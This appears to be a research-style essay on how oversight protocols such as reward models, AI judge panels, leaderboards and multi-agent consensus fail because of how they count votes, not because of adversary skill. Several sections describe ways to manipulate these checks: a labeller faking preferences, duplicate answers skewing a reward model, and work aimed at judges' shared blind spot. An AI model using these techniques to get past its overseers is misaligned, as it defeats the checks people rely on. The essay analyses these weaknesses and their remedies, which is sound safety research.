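# Oversight protocols that weak or random adversaries can break

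## What it means for a protocol's structure to cause its failure

An oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules by which people or AI systems submit, check and combine judgements to reach a decision. Suppose a committee of five oversees an automated process and can stop it only if all five members vote to do so. The process goes wrong, and four members vote to stop it, but the fifth never answers, so it keeps running. The result is the same whether the fifth member is hostile, is ill or missed the email. If the rules had required only four votes, the committee would have stopped the process.

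The committee's problem has nothing to do with cleverness, though people often judge oversight of AI by how clever a system would have to be to get past it. Here, an adversary is any participant whose inputs could make a protocol fail, whether or not it intends to, and its skill is its ability to persuade, search, plan or program. A structural failure is one that still occurs when the adversary's skill is removed and disappears when the rule changes. The subject has no settled name, and work on it comes from social choice theory (the mathematics of voting), distributed computing, research on debate between AI systems, and tests with groups of language models.

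### Four kinds of oversight protocol

In learning from human preferences, people pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring outputs, and the developer trains the first model to earn high scores. The method suits tasks that people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as making a robot do a backflip, an example from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). Fitting a reward model combines many people's choices into one score, so it is a way of counting votes.

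A panel of AI judges is closer to an ordinary vote. Several language models grade the same answer, and the majority decides the verdict. Developers use models because people cannot grade as many answers, and they use several because they expect models from different companies to make different mistakes. But their mistakes can overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that together they supplied about as much information as two independent voters.

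Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to check in each setting.

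Groups of agents that must agree have no judge. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a starting number between 0 and 50 and had the agents exchange proposals until two thirds of them voted to stop or 50 rounds had passed. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, but with small language models and no adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Most of the failed runs stalled or ran out of time. Computer scientists call this a liveness failure, meaning that the group reaches no decision, as opposed to a wrong one, and the committee with the silent member has the same problem.

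### Rules about counting, timing and effort

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which sets out a formal language for software development by AI agents, includes a simulation of five automated reviewers, some of which are faulty and always return the same verdict. When the faulty reviewers always approve, the damage depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the reviewers' votes into one decision. With two such reviewers, 2.2% of bad work passes under a majority rule and less than 1% under a unanimity rule. When a single faulty reviewer always objects, no good work passes under any of the four voting rules, because a separate rule makes any serious objection final before the votes are counted. One reviewer can therefore block the software indefinitely, which is the reverse of the committee case, where one member could keep the process running.

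A timing rule sets who acts when, how many turns there are, and what happens at the deadline. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knows nothing else would favour Bali after the first answers, Alaska after Alice's objection, and Bali again after Bob's reply, so the choice of turn limit may decide the answer. Ideally the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, but a fixed limit may end it sooner.

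A resource rule sets how many attempts, submissions, computations or hours of review each side gets. In the software protocol, an agent whose work draws a warning gets a set number of attempts to repair it, and after that the task goes to a person. An agent that cannot repair anything will use every attempt and then take up a person's time on every task that draws a warning.

### Two tests for a structural failure

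Researchers can test whether a failure is structural by replacing the adversary with less skilled ones, down to one with no skill at all, and checking whether the protocol still fails. They can then bring back the original adversary, change the rule, and check whether the failure goes away.

Either test can mislead on its own. If all five simulated reviewers from the earlier example approve everything, bad work gets through every time, and the reviewers have no skill. But no way of counting five identical votes would have helped, so the problem is the lack of honest inputs, not the counting rule. In a debate, a persuasive debater might win with a false answer but would have lost if the opponent had one more turn. The rule matters here, but if a debater typing random words would have lost under either rule, the original win also depended on skill.

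The experiment in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) comes close to a clean version of the first test. Four language models played a stag hunt, a standard game about trust. In each round, every player announces a one-word plan and then chooses stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. A player who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and a player who chooses stag while anyone else chooses hare earns nothing. The four models all chose stag in 77% of rounds. A fixed script that always announced "stag" and always chose hare then replaced one of them. The share of rounds in which all four players chose stag necessarily fell to zero, because the script never chose it. When the script still announced "stag" but chose hare at random half of the time, the share was 12%.

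The 12% is more informative than the zero. If the other three players had carried on as before, a fourth who flipped a coin would have roughly halved the original figure, to about 40%. The unanimity rule directly caused that part of the drop. The other players' reactions to betrayal caused the rest, as their rate of choosing stag fell from 97% in the first round to 48% by the fifth. El Mir and colleagues did not run the second test, but a rule that paid out when three of four players chose stag would at least have stopped a lone defector from holding the figure at zero.

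Anand and Pappas (2026) did change the rule for reaching agreement in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Fifteen honest agents, each running a small language model, tried to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, while hostile agents pushed for high or low numbers to split the group. At one setting, the honest agents agreed in nine of ten trials with no hostile agents present, and in none of ten with two. The researchers then had each honest agent discard the highest and lowest proposals before choosing, removing as many from each end as there were hostile agents. With two hostile agents, the group then agreed in all ten trials. Ten trials is a small number, but discarding extreme proposals also helped at the other settings.

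However, in a separate run with no hostile agents, discarding extreme proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Some of what looks like sabotage in such experiments is therefore the group's own difficulty in converging, and a fair measurement of sabotage has to subtract it.

Changing a rule to prevent one failure can also introduce another. In the software protocol, taking away a reviewer's power to halt the work would protect against a reviewer who always objects, but it would also let through a defect that only one reviewer had noticed. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* accepts the risk of needless halts to avoid missing defects, on the grounds that a person can see and clear a halted task, while a missed defect ships unnoticed. That is a reasonable choice for software, where a delay usually does little harm, but it would be a worse one for the committee if stopping the process were itself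 dangerous.

### How much skill the adversary needs

A zero-skill adversary acts at random, always gives the same answer, or stops responding. These behaviours can have very different effects on the same protocol. Suppose the committee meets weekly, four members vote to stop every time, and the fifth flips a coin. On average the committee stops the process at its second meeting, but if the fifth member never answers, the committee never stops the process.

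A scripted adversary follows one simple fixed behaviour, which takes knowledge of the rules but no skill. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a scheme that selects responses from agents that report high confidence in their answers, and points out that the scheme assumes hostile agents report their confidence honestly. A script that always reports full confidence would exploit that assumption, whatever the question.

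A simple scripted attack can do much more damage than random behaviour. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks with the same number of nodes and links. In the first, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the second, most had few and a handful had very many. Removing 5% of the second network's nodes at random left the typical distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. This attack needs only a list of nodes sorted by number of links. In the first network, targeted removals had about the same effect as random ones, so the second network's weakness to the scripted attack came from its structure.

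Skilled adversaries adapt, argue and plan, and language models instructed to cause trouble can usually do the same to some degree. Berdoz and colleagues told their hostile agents to appear cooperative and to invent reasons for their proposals. Agreement fell sharply when even one of these agents joined a group of eight. The result does not show whether the invented reasons caused the drop or whether a silent participant would have caused one as large.

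### What worst-case theorems leave open

Distributed computing has a long tradition of assuming nothing about the adversary. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including at random. Anand and Pappas restate a classic theorem about fully connected networks with reliable and synchronised communication. If B of the N agents are Byzantine, an algorithm that guarantees exact agreement exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Tolerating three Byzantine agents therefore requires at least ten agents in total.

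It is tempting to conclude that three Byzantine agents of any description will break a group of nine. The theorem says less than that, because its two halves quantify differently:

- When N ≥ 3B + 1, there is an algorithm that works against every behaviour. Random behaviour is one of them, so the guarantee covers it.
- When N < 3B + 1, for every algorithm there is some behaviour that defeats it. That behaviour may need careful coordination, such as telling different members different things at the right moment, and random noise may almost never produce it.

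Anand and Pappas's filter kept working after the number of hostile agents had passed the theoretical limit, because those agents proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. An adversary that proposed numbers inside the honest agents' range might have got through. Below the limit, the theory guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. Without the filter, language models failed to reach agreement when two of the seventeen agents were hostile, far below the limit. An impossibility theorem is a good reason to look for a structural failure, but finding one takes a test with a random, constant or silent participant, or a proof about such a participant.

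### Older accounts of structure and risk

Similar ideas appear in accident research and AI policy. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the reactor's manufacturer blamed the operators for not following procedure. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, replied in 1981 that such accidents "emerge from the characteristics of the systems themselves". He thought they could not be prevented, because where parts interact in ways nobody can anticipate and trouble in one spreads quickly to others, small faults will sometimes combine into a large one however good the training is. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, and that simpler designs with looser links can usually do the same job. Structural failures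 of protocols fit their view better, since by definition a change of rule removes them. In AI policy, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse covers only the last person or system in a chain of causes. They added a structural perspective, concerned with incentives and competition, in which changing one agent's behaviour often barely changes the risk. This resembles the first test, though in the committee example the problem remains if the fifth member is less skilled but disappears if that member simply answers.

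### The question for arguments from scale

If a participant that answers at random, or never answers, can break an oversight protocol, what does a model's measured weakness establish about that protocol's safety, and which of its failures would stronger overseers, more judges or more data repair? The first question matters because some arguments for the safety of AI depend on how capable models are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, includes an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because tests show it lacks the capability to cause harm. Shah and colleagues apply it to misuse by people. Applied to oversight, the argument would be that a model is too weak to defeat the people and programs checking it. The second question matters because Shah and colleagues also expect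 monitoring to benefit as AI grows more capable, and Kohli describes the intuition behind panels, that adding judges should always help.

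## Combining human preferences: strategic labellers, duplicates and careless voters

Suppose ten people score a model's answer from 0 to 10, and they give 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The mean and the median are both 7. If one of the people who gave an 8 enters 0 instead, the mean falls to 6.2 and the median stays at 7. On this scale, one person in ten can't move the mean by more than a point. If the scale had no limits, the same person could enter −1,000, and the mean would drop to −93.8 while the median stayed at 7.

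Statisticians compare rules like these by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to push the result as far as they like. With ten scores on an unlimited scale, it is one in ten for the mean and five in ten for the median. Adding more people does little to protect the mean, since one bad score in a thousand is still enough, but breaking the median always takes half of the panel.

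But the median is not always the safer choice. If five people give 0 and five give 10, both the mean and the median are 5. If one person switches from 10 to 0, the mean falls to 4 but the median falls to 0. A limited scale restricts how far one person can move the mean, and the median works well only when the honest scores are fairly close together. The filter that Anand and Pappas gave their agents, which discards the highest and lowest proposals, falls between the mean and the median as a method, and its breakdown point depends on how many proposals it discards.

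### What the voting theorems establish

Many rules take rankings instead of scores. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If such a rule can elect at least three alternatives and no single voter decides every outcome, then in at least one situation a voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their ranking.

For example, suppose ten voters choose among A, B and C. The alternative with the most first places wins, and A wins any tie with B. Four voters put A first, four put B first, and two rank C first, B second and A last. A wins the tie. If one of C's supporters puts B first instead, B beats A by five to four, and that voter prefers B to A.

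The misreport arguably improved the result, since six of the ten voters prefer B to A. In these theorems, manipulation means that a voter gains by misreporting, judged by the voter's own true ranking, whether or not the group or anyone relying on its decision loses. A reviewer who votes at random isn't trying to gain anything but can still tip a close decision the wrong way, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

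The theorem also leaves open how often manipulation is possible. From 1989 onwards, some researchers hoped to protect elections with rules under which finding a profitable misreport could take an impractical amount of computation. This was an early version of the argument that adversaries are too weak to break a protocol. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked how often a random misreport would succeed. They assumed that every ranking was equally likely for every voter, then replaced a randomly chosen voter's ranking with a random new one. For rules that treat the three alternatives alike, the chance that the voter prefers the new result is at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters and ε is the share of all possible elections whose outcome would have to change to turn the rule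 into a dictatorship.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more alternatives. Their main theorem concerns the chance that at least one voter could manipulate a random election. With q alternatives, that chance is at least

ε² / (10⁴ × n³ × q³⁰)

For ten voters and four alternatives, the denominator is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the bound is about 8.7 × 10⁻²⁶ times ε². Isaksson and colleagues call the chance that a random change succeeds "non-negligible". In this field, the word means only that a probability shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the number of voters and alternatives, so a non-negligible event may still be too rare for anyone to ever see.

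Another theorem in the same work is stronger when there are few alternatives, and raises the bound for this election to 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ε². The corresponding bound for a random change by a random voter is 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ ε², less than one in a trillion.

These are minimums, though, and the true chances can be much higher. One example is the ordinary rule that the alternative with the most first places wins, with the first voter's ranking settling any ties. With ten random voters and four alternatives, ties for first place occur 28% of the time, and in most of them some voter can get a better result by switching. Counting only the ties, a random change by a random voter gets that voter a better result more than 1% of the time, which is over ten billion times the proven minimum.

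The tie-breaking rule in that example gives the first voter a special role. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, cite a theorem that no rule for ten voters and four alternatives can treat all the voters alike and all the alternatives alike, so some such unfairness is unavoidable here. Their own result doesn't require the rule to treat alternatives alike, but the bound for this election then falls to about 10⁻²⁰⁶ times ε¹⁵. They say their bounds are not tight and they did not try to optimise them.

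The theorems show that no reasonable voting rule is completely safe from misreporting, and that voters can find some opportunities to gain by misreporting despite computational difficulty. They do not give a usable failure rate, and Friedgut and colleagues note that real votes may be far from uniformly random. Computation is not much of an obstacle in a small election. With four alternatives, a voter who knows the rule and everyone else's rankings can try all 24 possible orderings.

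### How a reward model counts votes

Developers who train language models on human preferences rarely ask for full rankings. They fit a reward model to labellers' choices between pairs of answers. The usual approach assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y depends only on the gap between their scores, r(x) and r(y):

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

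If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If x scores 2.3 points higher, it wins about 91% of the time, and if it scores 4.6 points higher, it wins about 99% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the labellers' yes-or-no choices most likely. The scores have no natural limit, so if x won every comparison, a wider gap would always fit better. Developers therefore add a penalty for large scores.

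When the data cover every pair of answers equally, a reward model's fitted scores rank the answers by their average win rate against all the others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on this fact, which it credits to earlier work. Average win rate is close to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an alternative one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Fitting a reward model is therefore much like running a Borda count, and it has some of the same weaknesses.

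One of these failures needs no adversary. Suppose labellers choose A over B a third of the time. Everybody might mildly prefer B and pick it two times in three. Or half of them might love B and almost always pick it, while the other half mildly prefer A and pick it two times in three. The pooled choices look the same, but the average preference for B is much stronger in the second case, and there is no limit to how much stronger it can be. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can recover the average from data like these, however many comparisons it gets. Recording who made each choice would at least distinguish the two cases.

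### One labeller who misreports

Some methods do keep the labellers separate. They estimate how much weight each person puts on various features of an answer, then combine the estimates. One such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, trains the model to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, using cautious estimates of those rewards. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single labeller who misreports can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad.

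Their proof rests on an example, which is easier to follow with numbers in it. Suppose eleven labellers judge answers on accuracy, mentions of a certain brand, and bullet points. Ten of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about the brand, also with a weight of 1. No weight can be higher than 10. The model can give one of two answers:

| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points |
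|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, A is worth 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.1, all of it to the eleventh labeller. The model learns to give A, and the eleventh labeller gets nothing. So the eleventh labeller pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10. B now appears to be worth 9.95, which just beats A, and the model learns to give B.

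In practice, the labeller compares pairs of answers, and the method infers the weights from their choices. If they picked the answer with more bullet points nearly every time, the method would infer a weight for bullet points close to the maximum. A simple script could do this, and it requires some knowledge of which features the other labellers ignore, but no persuasion or planning. A labeller who picked at random would not do this damage, because the method would infer weights close to zero and their choices would have little effect on the total.

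The example depends on the honest labellers having mild preferences. Their ten weights of 1 add up to the maximum weight that one person can claim. If each of them had cared twice as much about accuracy, A would have been worth 19.8 and the lie would have failed. In the general version of the proof, the honest weights shrink as the group grows, so adding labellers never helps. This is legitimate in a worst-case argument, but it does not show that one labeller among thousands usually has this much power.

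### The median remedy and its cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a median. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight on each feature, and trains the model on a cautious version of the result. In the example above, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for brand mentions and bullet points, whatever the eleventh labeller reports, so the model gives answer A.

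Complete protection against strategic labellers can greatly reduce total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if honesty is always a labeller's best policy. They used the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must follow one fixed labeller, choose between two fixed options, or mix rules of these types at random. In the worst case, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of labellers. With eleven labellers, that is a loss of more than 90%. This happens, for instance, when the method follows a labeller who slightly prefers an option that is worthless to the other ten over one that everybody likes.

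The median method avoids this result by using stronger assumptions and giving a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the trained model can set each feature of its answers independently of the rest. Real features are often linked, since a more thorough answer is usually also a longer one. The two answers in the table break the assumption too, although the median happens to pick the right one there.

The method is also only approximately strategyproof. Because it estimates each labeller's weights from a limited number of choices, a labeller can still gain a little by lying. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the whole range of answers the model might give.

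The proven limit on how much satisfaction the method loses, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The √(d/k) term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the group grows. The k√(d/n) term comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labellers. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this second term constant, so the whole project needs eight times as many. These terms give an upper limit, and actual losses may be smaller, but the theory does not support adding labellers without also collecting more comparisons from each one.

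Another drawback of the median, particularly for oversight, is that it gives a few people who have noticed a real problem no more influence than a lone liar. If only four of the eleven labellers cared whether an answer was safe for children, the median weight on that feature would be zero.

### Duplicate answers

Honest labellers can also get a bad result because of which answers the developer asked them to compare. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, and three groups of labellers:

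- 40% like A best, then B, then C.
- 30% like C best, then A, then B.
- 30% like B best, then C, then A.

People are somewhat inconsistent, so the favourite does not always win. Overall, A beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. The next table shows each answer's average win rate against the others, before and after somebody adds an exact duplicate of C.

| Answer | Average win rate, three answers | Average win rate, with a second copy of C |
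|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 46% | 47% |

Adding a second copy of C moves B ahead of A, even though nobody's opinion has changed. B does well against C, so the copy gives it another easy opponent, while A usually loses to C by a small margin and now faces it twice. Since the fitted scores follow average win rates, the reward model also ranks B above A.

This takes no skill. A model that keeps producing nearly the same answer could cause it by accident, and so could a developer who collects answers from several similar models. More comparisons would not help, because the proof already assumes that the data match the labellers' true win rates exactly.

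Procaccia and colleagues also produced the effect with real text. They had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write descriptions of Paris and imitate labellers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model they trained on the original set scored romance highest, but when they added near-duplicates, it scored art highest. The experiment used a single question and simulated labellers, and they do not claim to know how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

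The proposed repair is to weight each answer by how different it is from the others. If every possible answer is a point in space, an answer's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of its two answers. In one illustration, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added close to one of the heavier corners, it gets a weight of 0.395 and its neighbour's weight drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. In the example with A, B and C, the two copies of C would split a single answer's weight between them, and A would lead again.

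Procaccia and colleagues proved that with this weighting, a close enough duplicate barely changes the fitted scores. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same when they added the near-duplicates. The trouble with duplicates therefore comes from how the scores are fitted.

However, the proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly. For text, similarity usually means the distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from the words. Two answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose could be very close by that measure, yet one of them could be dangerous. The weighting also gives the most weight to answers unlike the rest, so an adversary who can no longer gain influence by submitting copies might gain it by submitting strange answers.

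### Careless voters and missing votes

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a public website that ranks language models in much the same way that a reward model ranks answers. Visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and sorts the models by score. It has published some of its votes, so researchers can change a few and recalculate the ranking.

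Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 votes on 64 models, assumed that they were all correct, and replaced some of them to see how the rankings of three models changed. With 10% of the votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. When an adversary instead cast that 10% in favour of the model being tracked, each of the three models rose, one by four places and the others by at least seven.

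The difference in direction makes sense because a random vote is as likely to help a model as to hurt it. If one model beats another 60% of the time and a tenth of the votes become random, it still wins 59% of the time. Random votes spread evenly across the models narrow the gaps between them, and mostly change the order of models that are so close that luck decides. The three test models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so luck could easily have affected their ranks. Gathering more votes should reduce this effect, but it would not reduce the effect of hostile votes if they stayed at 10% of the total, because they all push the same way.

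Some of the movement would have happened without carelessness, since replacing the same 10% with fresh votes from honest visitors would also have moved some closely ranked models.

Careless votes are hard to find afterwards because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students, gave them unlimited time and asked them to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as organisation and reasoning. Even these committed students agreed very little. A vote against the majority may therefore be careless, or it may reflect different taste.

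Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that deleting two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and without those losses it moved from second place to first. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

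The model that moved into first place overtook another version of GPT-4 with almost the same score, so a reader who took the ranking to mean that the two were about equally good would not have been misled. The result is a good reason not to care much about which model is first, but it does not show that two votes could have put a poor model at the top.

Finding the two votes that mattered also required searching the entire set. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared chosen changes with random ones on the same votes. Reversing 30 chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, while reversing 30 random votes changed almost nothing. Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in their network with a few heavily linked nodes. But 30 votes is about 0.05% of the total, so this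 comparison does not contradict the finding that a model can move five places when 10% of votes are careless.

The studies therefore measure different things, and a ranking could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Careless voters are zero-skill adversaries, and their effect shows how well the ranking holds up when some people vote without trying. Removing chosen votes is a worst case, though Huang and colleagues do not assume that anybody intends it. It shows how much a conclusion depends on a few votes that could easily have gone the other way.

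Better votes and a stricter rule for ranking one model above another both make rankings harder to change. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully designed questions and expert judges, Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that the experts and the questions may explain the difference. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that if one model counts as better than another only when their margins of error do not overlap, reversing an order takes about 13 times as many changes on average. With this simple change of rule, the number of reversed votes needed at one place in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 1 to 12, which is still very few out of more than 57,000.

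### What the ranking site has changed

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena added a filter on 17 September 2025 that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. Zhao and colleagues had thought this approach promising, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. On 18 September, the site began to mark the scores of models it had tested anonymously before their release as preliminary until they collect enough new votes. These private tests, of which LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300, raise a separate problem about how many attempts each developer gets.

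The number of votes has also grown, to more than three million by LMArena's count. This should reduce the effect of chance on the rankings, at least for models that appear often, but it does less to stop deliberate manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that about a thousand votes could alter the ranking in an offline simulation without protections against automated voting. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on defences.

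Outsiders can check some of this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, and logs changes of method, under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But when two votes can decide first place, a recount of a fraction of the votes may produce a different winner even if the site has done everything correctly. The rules also keep changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a new source of votes for the image ranking as recently as 26 October 2026, so the experiments on the older set of 57,000 votes cannot show how sturdy the current rankings are. Repeating the 10% test on recent votes, with and without the filter, would show how much the filter helps. The filter would probably help least with visitors who vote carelessly only once or twice, because a user has to vote several times before any pattern appears.

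## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

The usual argument for having several judges instead of one is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct. If the voters are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the group's accuracy rises with its size and approaches 100%. Errors are independent when knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is.

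Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

A developer can check each judge's accuracy by testing it alone. Checking whether the judges err independently is harder, because the developer has to give them the same questions and compare their mistakes.

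### A blind spot that every judge shares

Suppose now that some items fall into a blind spot where every judge gives the wrong verdict, and that the judges err independently on everything else. If b is the chance that an item falls into the blind spot, and eₙ is the chance that a majority of n judges is wrong about an item outside it, the panel's error rate is

b + (1 − b) × eₙ

The second term can't be negative, so the panel's error rate never falls below b. Adding judges pushes eₙ towards zero but doesn't change b.

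For example, if b is 10% and each judge is right 88.9% of the time outside the blind spot, each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%.

| Number of judges | Panel's error rate, independent errors | Panel's error rate, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

Testing the judges one at a time would not distinguish these two panels. An adversary needs no skill to get past the second one, whose judges share a blind spot. If a model produces bad work at random and a tenth of it falls into the blind spot, at least that tenth gets through. A script that submits only work of the kind the judges misread gets through every time, even if approval requires a unanimous vote, because all the judges make the same mistake on that work.

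### How many votes a panel is worth

Nobody knows the size of a real panel's blind spot in advance, so researchers measure how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If each score has variance v, and the average correlation between two judges' scores is r, then the average of n scores has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

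m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten neighbours tells you less than interviewing ten strangers. If r is 0, nine judges count as nine independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. For any r above zero, adding judges can never raise the total above 1/r votes. In the blind spot example r is 0.44, so nine judges count as about 2.0 votes, and the limit for a panel of any size is 2.25.

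The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. The unlimited panel in the example is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than three independent judges, although it counts as only 2.25 votes under the formula. Correlations between pairs of judges can also fail to reveal a pattern among three or more. Suppose two judges each get a verdict wrong half of the time, independently, and a third is wrong whenever exactly one of the other two is. No two judges' errors are correlated, so the formula gives three votes. But whenever any judge is wrong, exactly two are, so the majority is wrong three-quarters of the time.

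In practice, when models' errors are highly correlated, their majority vote is usually less accurate than that of equally accurate independent models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined stock-market calls by three language models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent models with the same individual accuracy.

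An average over all cases can also hide where another vote would help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra source of evidence may be valuable only in the few cases where one vote can change the result, and that the effective number of votes is not designed to detect this.

### The nine-judge study

Kohli tested nine models as judges on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the first two, MNLI and SNLI, the judge determines whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority's label counted as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two answers to a prompt.

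On MNLI the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited panel of equally correlated judges would be worth 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges supplied 1.96 votes, and the next four added 0.22.

| Collection | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
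| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column slightly overstates how well a single judge would do in practice, since a developer needs the correct answers to know which judge is best. Panels also do better in other work, such as *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping. Its panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every one of its members. A low effective number means that most of the judges are redundant, but the panel can still be the best option available.

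Of the 1,000 MNLI items, there were 290 on which all nine judges were right and 51 on which all nine were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Each item has three possible labels, so the judges could all be wrong without agreeing, but on 29 of the 51 items they chose the same wrong label. The panel was therefore unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, which were wrong 37% of the time.

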